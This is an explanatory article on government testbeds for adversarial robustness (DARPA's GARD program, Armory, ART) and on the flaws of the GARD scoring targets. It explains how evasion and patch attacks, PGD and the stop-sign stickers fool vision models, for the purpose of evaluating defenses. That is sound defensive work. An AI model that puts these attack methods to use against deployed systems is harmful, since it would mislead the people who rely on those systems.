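# DARPA's GARD program, Armory and NIST's Dioptra: government testbeds for adversarial robustness and their use in defense acquisition

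## Deceptive inputs and the trouble with robustness scores before 2019

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when somebody alters its inputs, or the data it learns from, to make it fail. Two US government agencies have sponsored open-source testbeds for measuring it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, paid for Armory through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program, which ran from 2019 to 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, built Dioptra. Armory runs on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that began at IBM. The problem that motivated this software was clear by 2018. Research teams were publishing robustness scores that nobody could compare, and many of the scores collapsed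 when someone made a serious attempt to defeat the models.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel, and produces a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that multiply the pixels, until the right label usually scores highest. An attacker can use the same mathematics but keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the error.

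Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph of a panda. They computed the gradient of the model's error, which tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the error worse. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the error and η the change the attacker adds. The step size ε was 0.007, which equals the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record after GoogLeNet, the network under attack, converts the pixel values to its own numerical scale. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts that GoogLeNet labeled the altered image a gibbon, although a person sees the same panda.

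Such a small step is enough because the changes add up. Suppose a linear model takes as input a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and every weight has magnitude 0.01. Moving each number by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the model's output by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by about 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

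An attacker who cannot edit the image file can change the scene instead. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), a printed sticker on a table made a classifier label the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The attacker did not need to know in advance what else would be in the picture.

The best-known case is an altered stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimized one pattern over many views of the sign at different distances and angles. They confined the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti and penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real sign, their classifier labeled it Speed Limit 45 from all 15 stationary camera positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car.

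DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the announcement of GARD, attributes the error to machine learning "used by a self-driving car", but a person drove the car in the experiment. The team filmed from it with a smartphone at up to 20 miles an hour, cropped each image by hand and then ran the images through a classifier it had trained itself. When a program chose the crop semi-randomly, the stickers produced the intended wrong label about 70% of the time. The attack was real, but its success rate was specific to that camera, classifier and cropping method. Eykholt and colleagues noted that no standard method existed for testing physical attacks, so they had devised their own.

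### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

The panda and the stop sign are both evasion attacks, which change a model's input when the model is in use. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the trained model makes errors. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025) also describes backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger an error. An adversarial patch is a printed or digitally inserted pattern that occupies one area of a scene and misleads a vision model.

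Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. A transfer attack doesn't require even query access. The attacker builds a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the target. NIST counts transfer as a black-box method, but the difference in access matters when comparing results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that transfer works surprisingly often, even between models with different designs and training data.

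The same guide recommends testing defenses against white-box attackers, following a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century. A defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key or a fresh random draw, but should assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

An evaluator with full access to a model's weights can still run a poor attack, such as a stock one that the defense happens to disrupt. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed.

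### What the scores left out

A robustness score is usually the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker can alter each input up to a set limit, called the perturbation budget. Ideally, the score would reflect the most damaging change to each input within that budget. Nobody can search all the possible changes to an image, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. The resulting score is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

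Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training, a defense that adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Carlini and colleagues warn that the one-step attack was never a strong test, and that a model can learn to resist it by distorting the gradient near each image, even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

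In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked how common this was in nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. All nine papers argued for robustness to white-box attack without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which left an attacker with no useful slope to follow. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set.

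| Method | Test images | Budget | Accuracy in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
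| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (root-mean-square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

Unless marked otherwise, the budget is the largest permitted change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where a paper combined its method with adversarial training, the figure is for the method alone. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more classes, and MNIST, by far the easiest of the three, contains handwritten digits. A reader in 2018 could not tell from the published numbers whether Defense-GAN was better than PixelDefend.

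The attacks used in testing varied as much as the data. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested with a single gradient step. Because the network changes at random on every run, one gradient is nearly useless, so Athalye and colleagues averaged ten at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%. Random resizing's developers had dismissed an attack over its full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled from that range instead, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. When a defense contained an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding, they ran it normally in the forward direction and substituted a smooth approximation when working backward to the pixels.

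Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available, which made their defenses slow to check. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating them.

The study covered only nine papers from one conference and left out defenses with proofs. But those papers had passed peer review and claimed robustness against the hardest kind of attacker, so they were hardly the weakest of their year. Many defenses outside the study failed as well. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), citing work from 2018 to 2020, reports that adaptive attacks broke more than 50 defenses from top venues. The two methods in the table whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training, and neither classified even half of the attacked images correctly. In *Position*, a paper mainly about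 language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

### Repeatable, reproducible, durable

People who ask for a trustworthy robustness score may want it to be repeatable, reproducible or durable. A score is repeatable if the same team gets the same number when it reruns the test, and reproducible if another team gets that number too. It is durable if the number still holds when attackers improve.

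Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% when they ran the developers' attack. Accuracy fell to 30% under their own attack, which replaced the encoding's jump from zero to one with a ramp when computing gradients. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

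In the original results, attack images made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the developers had achieved with white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the target. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. When the attacker who knows more does worse, the most likely explanation is that the white-box attack is failing for technical reasons.

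A shared testbed that fixes the data, the budget and the code can greatly improve the repeatability and reproducibility of results, but making those results durable is harder. Carlini and colleagues hold that running existing attacks with default settings against a new defense is not sufficient, because those attacks were tuned on older defenses, so someone has to study the new one and try to break it.

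Shared code can also spread mistakes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared different libraries' versions of the same attacks, scoring each by how closely it matched the best result from any tested attack. On CIFAR-10, a widely used attack called APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The team traces such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of error function. Laboratories that all ran the weaker version could reproduce one another's robustness scores exactly, even though those scores were too high.

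### How the US military tests what it buys

Developmental testing takes place while a contractor and the military program office are still building a system. Engineers check the design against its specifications and fix what fails. Operational testing comes later, when military users operate the system under realistic conditions and testers independent of the program judge whether it does the job. The services have their own test teams, while the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets policy and oversees major programs. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) explains this arrangement and reports an order to cut DOT&E by more than half.

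An acquisition official, not the testers, decides whether to accept or field a system. The official weighs the test results against cost, schedule and military need, and a bad test report does not by itself stop a purchase. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, developmental tests on data that the model has never seen can expose an attack that lowers general performance, and operational tests can expose the effects of the environment. Neither can cover every possible backdoor trigger, so the study recommends that red teams, groups that play the enemy, work closely with the testers. It also cautions that ordinary intrusion into a system's software and networks may be a larger danger than attacks on the model.

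DARPA pays universities and companies to develop ideas and prototypes, and for GARD it promised theory, new defenses and a testbed. It does not run the military services' developmental or operational tests or decide what they accept or field, so Armory could affect a purchase only if a program office, contractor or test organization chose to use it.

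## The 2019 GARD solicitation and its numerical targets

DARPA invited proposals for GARD on February 12, 2019, with a deadline of April 11. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes an arms race in which attackers kept finding ways around each new defense and researchers were growing pessimistic. DARPA considered adversarial training promising but slow, and objected that it protected a model only against the type of change its developers had prepared for. For example, a model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel can still fail when someone puts a sticker in the scene.

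DARPA ruled out research aimed solely at specific attacks and asked for defenses that work against whole classes of threat. Hava Siegelmann, who managed the program for DARPA at its launch, pointed to the immune system as a model because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

The program's three objectives were to develop a theory of why deception works on machine-learning models and what makes a model defensible, write general defense algorithms, and build a framework for testing defenses in scenarios. The framework would let an evaluator determine which defense was most effective in a given situation with the resources available. A scenario specifies the task, dataset, threat model and metrics for one evaluation. The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

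### Teams, phases and the evaluator

DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the other two 18 months each. In the first phase, teams would defend models that used one sensor, such as a single camera. In the second, they would defend models that used several sensors of the same kind, and would face black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, and backdoors. In the third, they would have to handle white-box attacks and models that combined different kinds of sensor data, such as video and sound.

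The order was odd because white-box attacks were already the accepted test of a defense. Armory's *Scenarios*, the testbed's guide to its evaluation tasks, includes two tasks dated June 2020, before the third phase, with plans for black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks.

Every team that built defenses had to work on still images and on sound, video or both. DARPA wanted image datasets at least as large as ImageNet, because much of the earlier work had relied on data too simple to show whether a defense would work on a large model. It also required at least one evaluation in the physical world during each phase. Teams would undergo evaluations twice a year, with the main one near the end of each phase.

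DARPA expected to pay several teams to develop theory and defenses but only one to build the testbed. To avoid a conflict of interest, a firm that won work on defenses could not win any part of the testbed work. A company that wrote both a defense and the software for scoring it could favor its own product, even unintentionally. The testbed team would also write the reference attacks and the baseline defenses, the known, simple methods against which DARPA would compare the new ones.

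A separate Government Evaluator, a role not open to bidders under the solicitation, would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations on the testbed, so a defense team would control neither the attack it faced nor the baseline it had to beat. But all the teams could join the discussion about scenarios, DARPA promised them ample notice before each evaluation, and the Government would define the list of attacks ahead of time. That is reasonable in a research program, where the aim is to learn which ideas work, though a defense that succeeds against an attack its developers have prepared for may do worse against one they haven't.

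DARPA (2021) credits the testbed and its accompanying tools and data to Two Six Technologies, IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. MITRE generated datasets and scenarios for Armory. The solicitation had assigned the job of devising scenarios to the Government Evaluator. Intel was the prime contractor for a team developing defenses with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Georgia Tech put its own share at $1.3 million.

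### Two ratios from four scores

DARPA wanted to compare a new defense both with having no defense and with an existing one. That takes four scores, which can be accuracy or any other measure where higher is better:

- **N** is the model's score with no attack and no defense.
- **P** is its score under attack with no defense.
- **B** is its score under attack with the baseline defense.
- **M** is its score under attack with the new defense.

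The Defense Figure of Merit, or DFOM, is the share of the lost performance that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, or DIBD, compares the new defense's gain with the baseline's:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and an attack cuts its accuracy to 10%. A baseline defense raises it to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 50%. The new defense restores 40 of the 80 points lost, so its DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5. The baseline restores 20 points, so the new defense's DIBD is 40/20, or 2. A DFOM of 1 would mean the defense restored all the lost accuracy, and a negative DFOM would mean it reduced accuracy further.

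DARPA said the ultimate goal of a defense was to beat the baseline. It considered DIBD the better metric for comparing results across scenarios, reasoning that a hard scenario would limit both the baseline and the new defense. As an example of a baseline, it gave the Madry defense, one of the two forms of adversarial training that had held up in the 2018 study.

Both ratios depend on how good the attack is. DARPA listed a third quantity, N − M, and warned that a team could game it by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. DFOM has a similar weakness, because M also rises when the attacker ignores the defense. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a paper funded by GARD, tested JPEG compression as a defense for a model that finds objects in overhead images. Compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the attacker's pattern. On a scale of 0 to 100, the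 model scored 27.2 without an attack and 7.1 with a 75-by-75-pixel adversarial patch. JPEG compression raised the score under attack to 17.8 when the attacker ignored the compression, for a DFOM of 0.53. When the attacker took the compression into account, the score was only 9.5 and the DFOM 0.12.

Neither ratio includes the defended model's score on unaltered inputs. A defense that damages ordinary performance can't reach a DFOM near 1, because a model rarely scores higher under attack than without one, but at lower values the damage can go unnoticed. In the example above, a defended classifier that is right half the time under attack gets a DFOM of 0.5 whether it is right 90% or 50% of the time on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images could matter more than the DFOM to a military user who expects attacks to be rare.

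### What the targets required

DARPA set a DFOM target and a DIBD target for each phase. The DFOM targets were the same for images, sound and video, but from the second phase the DIBD targets were much higher for sound and video. A defense had to exceed these values:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
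| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

By the end of the program, then, DARPA hoped for defenses that would restore more than 95% of what an attack took away. The DIBD figures are harder to interpret, because the two metrics are not independent. Dividing the top and bottom of DIBD by N − P gives:

DIBD = [(M − P) / (N − P)] / [(B − P) / (N − P)]

DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's. A defense can't normally restore more than the whole loss, so its DFOM is at most 1. A DIBD above 100 is therefore possible only if the baseline restores less than 1% of the loss. If the baseline restores 5%, even a perfect defense has a DIBD of only 20.

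By the same arithmetic, a DIBD target makes no difference if the baseline is weak enough, because every defense that meets the DFOM target also meets the DIBD target. If the baseline is too strong, no defense can meet the DIBD target.

| Targets (DFOM / DIBD) | DIBD target adds nothing if the baseline restores no more than | DIBD target is out of reach if the baseline restores at least |
|---|---|---|
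| Phase 1, all inputs (0.3 / 1.3) | 23% | 77% |
| Phase 2, image (0.7 / 2) | 35% | 50% |
| Phase 2, sound and video (0.7 / 10) | 7% | 10% |
| Phase 3, image (0.95 / 3) | 32% | 33% |
| Phase 3, sound and video (0.95 / 100) | 0.95% | 1% |

In the third phase, the two limits are so close together that the DIBD target was either redundant or impossible to meet for practically any baseline that helps at all.

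DARPA did not explain why it set so much higher targets for audio and video than for images. It noted that nobody had published physical attacks or defenses for audio, and that most video work applied still-image methods frame by frame. It may have expected the baselines in both areas to be nearly useless. But when the baseline's gain is close to zero, tiny changes in it produce huge changes in the ratio.

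Armory's developers later published baseline results for a model that recognizes human actions in video, using 100 test videos. In one test, the attacker controlled a border covering 15% of each frame. Accuracy fell from 92% to zero, and the baseline defense, video compression, restored the correct result for only one video. A new defense that restored the full 92% would have a DIBD of 92. A defense that classified every video correctly would have a DIBD of 100, still short of the target of more than 100. In three of the 15 tests, accuracy was zero both with and without the baseline defense, so calculating DIBD would require dividing by zero. A larger test set would reduce the rounding problem, but the result would still depend on a small number of videos.

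DARPA recognized that scores would vary with the inputs and asked for histograms as well as single numbers. It also wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the values from random input samples for a given attack, which is ambiguous. If an evaluator draws ten random sets of images and calculates a DFOM for each, a strict reading requires about nine of the ten to reach the target. A literal reading puts the target at the 90th percentile of the results, so only about one in ten has to reach it. The strict reading fits DARPA's purpose better, since it would prevent a team from passing because of one lucky sample. In the solicitation, DARPA didn't specify which reading it intended, or the size or number of the samples.

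On either reading, the rule deals with variation between inputs under one attack, so it could make a score more repeatable but could not show that the score would hold against a better attacker.

DARPA said it would weigh the results alongside the attacker's access to the model, the time, computing power and energy the defense needed, and the kinds of error it made. A defense that met its target might still be too slow or resource-intensive to use. It is also unclear whether a team had to meet both measures, because DARPA introduced the table of targets as expressing the goals in "DFOM or DIBD".

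### A worked example from Armory's xView results

In July 2021, Armory's developers updated baseline results for xView, a public collection of overhead images. The model under attack was Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector that draws a labeled box around each object it finds. Its score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many objects the model finds, how well it places the boxes and how many of its detections are false. The baseline defense was JPEG compression.

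Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* has results for 100 test images and two attacks that each put an adversarial patch in the image. Masked PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels inside the patch to increase the model's error. Robust DPatch also optimizes a patch, but is designed to produce one that keeps working when the image changes. The results include N, P and B, but they are not GARD program scores and include no new defense. N is 0.284 throughout. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

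| Attack | Patch (pixels) | P | B | B − P | Baseline's DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50×50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.003 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75×75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100×100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50×50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.009 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75×75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.038 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100×100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.008 | −0.07 |

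In four of the six rows, the model did worse under attack with the baseline defense than with none. JPEG compression removes detail that the detector needs, and it lowered the score on unaltered images from 0.284 to 0.232. Against the smaller or weaker attacks, the compression apparently hurt the score more than it helped.

Take Masked PGD with the 50×50 patch. The attack cuts the score from 0.284 to 0.142, and the baseline leaves it at 0.139. Suppose a new defense raises it to 0.200. Then:

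DFOM = (0.200 − 0.142) / (0.284 − 0.142) = 0.058 / 0.142 = 0.41

DIBD = (0.200 − 0.142) / (0.139 − 0.142) = 0.058 / −0.003 = −19.3

The defense restores 41% of the loss and has a DIBD of about −19. A better defense, with a score of 0.250, would have a DIBD of −36. DIBD is negative here for any defense that helps, falls further the more the defense helps, and is positive for one that does harm. For example, a defense that cut the score from 0.142 to 0.130 would have a DIBD of −0.012 / −0.003, or 4, which is above the final target of 3 for images. Its DFOM of −0.08 would show the harm, so readers need DFOM to interpret DIBD.

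With the 75×75 patch the baseline does help, raising the score from 0.071 to 0.094. Suppose the new defense reaches 0.150:

DFOM = (0.150 − 0.071) / (0.284 − 0.071) = 0.079 / 0.213 = 0.37

DIBD = (0.150 − 0.071) / (0.094 − 0.071) = 0.079 / 0.023 = 3.4

This defense would meet both first-phase targets and the final DIBD target, even though almost two-thirds of the damage remains. It would need a score above 0.273 to meet the final DFOM target, while a score above 0.140 is enough for a DIBD of 3. If DARPA required only one of the two measures, a mediocre defense could have met the program's final target for images simply because the baseline was poor.

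A difference of 0.003 on 100 images is also too small to show whether the baseline slightly hurts or slightly helps. Liu and colleagues used the xView model that Armory provides, but with 1,000 images and their own attack settings. They found that JPEG compression raised the score against the 50×50 patch from 8.4 to 11.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, even when the attacker accounted for the compression. With those figures, a useful defense would have a positive DIBD.

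The DIBD also depends on the choice of baseline. Against the 75×75 patch, Liu and colleagues' own defense scored 23.0, for a DFOM of 0.79. Its DIBD is 6.6 if the baseline is JPEG compression and 10.6 if it is adversarial training. The JPEG score varied with the position of the patch, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over three rounds. Raising that score by one standard deviation lowers the DIBD from 6.6 to 4.7, and reducing it by the same amount raises the DIBD to 11.4, while the DFOM stays the same.

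The four underlying scores are therefore more useful than DIBD alone for comparing defenses. Armory's *Measurement Overview* likewise lists separate metrics, including accuracy, word error rate, mAP and several measures of how much an attack changed the input, but not DFOM or DIBD. A user can calculate both by running the attack on the undefended model and on each defended model.

### What GARD left out

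DARPA excluded attacks on military and other government systems, as well as extensions of the work to military datasets. GARD was basic research into how machine learning fails. DARPA told bidders that the scenarios would not imitate any particular military system and that military-specific sensors were not the focus.

Public data such as xView lets other laboratories check results in a way they could not with classified imagery. Because the work was basic research on public data, DARPA expected to place no restrictions on publication, and in December 2021 it released the testbed and other tools for anyone to use. Bruce Draper, who was managing the program by then, compared the approach to cryptography, where technology improves because outsiders can try to break it.

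A good score on xView is weak evidence that a targeting system with a different camera, different objects and a different attacker would be robust. A program office that wanted to use the tools in acquisition would have to supply its own data and model, write a threat model for its own mission, and decide how much lost performance it could accept. GARD gave it no threshold for that decision, because DARPA wrote its targets to measure research progress, not fitness for use.

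*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Draper described GARD as being for developers in general, including the military, and that a related program would address the military more specifically. The Pentagon's operational testers at least knew of GARD, because DOT&E's website has a summary of the program, *GARD* (2022). In March 2025, DARPA still told prospective bidders for a later program that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield were unknown (DARPA, 2025).

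DARPA also limited GARD to published attacks. The testbed team would add new attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. Research teams could not use the program to invent their own attacks. If too few published attacks existed for a project, the government would negotiate a change to the work.

This rule made evaluations easier to reproduce, since anyone could look up the attack. It fits less well with the principle that every new defense needs an attack designed to break it. The evaluators had some freedom, because most of Armory's scenarios include plans for adaptive attacks, and a tester can often build one by aiming a published method at the whole defended system. Still, a DFOM of 0.95 under GARD's rules would have meant that a defense recovered 95% of the loss from known attacks, and an enemy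 could use unpublished methods of its own. A buyer who relied on such a score would need to keep the list of attacks current after the program ended and hire a red team to look for new ones.

Methods that only detect an attack were also out of scope. DARPA accepted detection as one part of a defense, and suggested that a system might respond to an attack by closing itself off from further input. But it held that detection alone does not solve the problem, because the model still can't do its job. DFOM reflects that view, since a model that gives no answer on attacked images has zero accuracy and scores zero, even if a detector correctly flags every one of them.

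When a human operator can take over, a military buyer might value a reliable warning that someone has tampered with an image more than a modest recovery in accuracy. The buyer would then want to know how many attacks the detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm. GARD's headline targets cover neither, but Armory can count true and false positives and record when a model declines to answer. A test organization could therefore use Armory to evaluate a detector if it set its own standard for passing.

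## ART and Armory: how an attack is run and a test repeated

ART supplies Armory's attacks and a common interface for running the same attack against many kinds of model. IBM released ART as open-source software in 2018 and later moved it to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Armory's download page on PyPI, *armory-testbed*, lists the foundation as ART's host. According to DARPA, ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and GARD then paid to develop it further.

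ART covers four families of attack. Evasion and poisoning attacks cause a model to make mistakes. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model until they have enough answers to build a copy of it. In an inference attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs to learn about its training data, for example whether it included a particular person's medical record. Armory's scenarios cover only evasion and poisoning, the two that involve deceiving a model.

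### One interface for every model

Developers build models with software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and each library has its own commands. Without a common interface, somebody with ten attacks and four libraries would have to write forty programs. ART avoids this with a wrapper, a layer of code around the model that gives it a standard set of commands. One returns the model's predictions, another trains the model, and a third returns the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input. Attacks use these commands, so their code doesn't depend on which library the model was built with.

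Wrapping a model in ART doesn't make every attack work on it. ART supports models made of decision trees, for example, but these have no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks won't work on them. A tester needs a method that uses only the model's predictions, or one that exploits the structure of the tree, such as ART's Decision Tree Attack.

The common interface also has drawbacks. ART accepted data only as NumPy arrays, a standard Python format for grids of numbers, so each exchange with a model meant converting the data and converting it back. Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this inefficient. Using NumPy can also interfere with attacks, because PyTorch calculates gradients by tracking every operation it performs, and it cannot track a defense that works on NumPy arrays outside PyTorch. An attacker who wants a gradient through that defense needs another way to get it.

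### Projected gradient descent

The attack on the panda photograph moved every pixel value once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for testing defenses, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and J is again the model's error on the correct label y. The symbol Π stands for the projection that gives the method its name, which brings the image back within the attacker's limit, ε. The attack runs as follows:

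1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the model and calculate the gradient of its error for each pixel value.
3. Move each value by α in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, put it back at exactly ε. If it is outside the valid range, usually 0 to 1, move it to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

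In a simple example, an attacker alters an image of two pixels, both with the value 0.50. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.10 and moves in steps of 0.04. If changes of u to the first pixel and v to the second increase the model's error by u + 10uv − 0.2v, the gradient is 1 + 10v for the first pixel and 10u − 0.2 for the second.

| After step | Change to pixel 1 (u) | Change to pixel 2 (v) | Gradient there | Increase in error |
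|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0, −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.032 |
| 2 | +0.08 | 0 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.080 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 1.4, 0.8 | 0.132 |
| 4 | +0.10 | +0.08 | 1.8, 0.8 | 0.164 |
| 5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 2.0, 0.8 | 0.180 |

In the first step, the gradient for the second pixel is negative, so the attack makes that pixel darker. The change to the first pixel reverses the sign of that gradient, so the attack makes the second pixel brighter from the second step on. In step 3, the change to the first pixel would reach +0.12, but the projection reduces it to +0.10.

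A one-step attack that used the whole budget would have moved the pixels to +0.10 and −0.10 and increased the error by only 0.02. PGD reached 0.18, the largest increase possible within that budget. If the model gives a wrong answer once the error has risen by 0.15, an evaluator who stopped after three steps would conclude that it withstood the attack, although a fourth step would have made it fail.

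The result also depends on the starting point. If the attack begins at −0.08 and −0.08, the first step takes it to −0.04 and −0.10. There the gradient for the first pixel is zero and the second pixel is already at its limit, so the attack is stuck with an increase of 0.02. Evaluators therefore often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

Other versions change how the attack chooses its direction. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes one that adds momentum:

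gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

The attack follows the sign of g, a running total of past gradients. μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and the division scales each new gradient to the same overall size. Momentum can keep the attack moving in its earlier direction where the latest gradient alone would reverse it.

The limit also depends on the medium. For speech recognition, Armory requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, so the speech must have more than 100 times the power of the attacker's noise. For a patch, the main limit is its size. Masked PGD, one of the attacks in the xView results, is the same method confined to the patch.

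### From configuration file to saved result

An Armory evaluation begins with a configuration file, a text file that lists the choices for one test. A user can run the whole test with a single command, `armory run`, followed by the file's location. A simple test of an image classifier might have these settings:

| Part of the file | What it sets | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software image and graphics processors | Armory 0.19.2, one processor |
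| Dataset | Test data | CIFAR-10 |
| Model | Code and trained weights | A small image classifier |
| Defense | Method and settings, or none | JPEG compression at quality 50 |
| Attack | Method and settings | PGD, 20 steps, limit 0.031 |
| Metric | What to measure | Accuracy and largest pixel change |
| Scenario | The program that runs the test | Image classification |

Armory first starts a Docker container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on different computers. The container holds particular versions of Python, PyTorch, ART and everything else the test needs, so the user's other software doesn't affect it. If the container's image, the dataset or the model's weights are missing, Armory downloads them, as Armory's *Getting Started* explains. It also connects folders on the user's computer to the container, including one where the results remain after Armory removes the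 container.

Inside the container, the scenario loads the model in its ART wrapper, adds the defense and prepares the attack. For each batch of test data, it records the model's predictions on the original inputs, runs the attack to produce altered inputs, and records the predictions on those. At the end, it writes the measurements to a results file.

One run without a defense therefore gives N and P, a second with the baseline defense gives B, and a third with the new defense gives M. These are the four scores used to calculate DFOM and DIBD. The two defended runs also measure performance on unaltered inputs.

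Armory can measure the attack as well as the model. Its perturbation metrics compare each original input with the altered one, so a reader can check that the attack stayed within its limit. For a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer, Armory scores the predictions against both the correct labels and the attacker's chosen ones. Suppose an attacker wants a model to read 100 stop signs as speed limit signs. If the model reads 20 correctly, 30 as speed limit signs and 50 as something else, its accuracy is 20% and the attack's success rate is 30%. A military user who cares about any error would look at the accuracy, while one who fears a specific deception would look at the attack's success rate.

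Armory can save the result for each input as well as the average. An evaluator can use the individual results to plot the histograms DARPA wanted and to check whether two defenses with the same score fail on the same images. Armory can also record the computing time for the model and the attack.

### Scenarios as code, and measuring inside a model

A scenario is the program that applies the settings in the configuration file. All of Armory's scenarios build on one base program, which reads the configuration, runs the evaluation and saves the results. The object detection scenario extends it to handle boxes as well as labels, since image classification has only labels.

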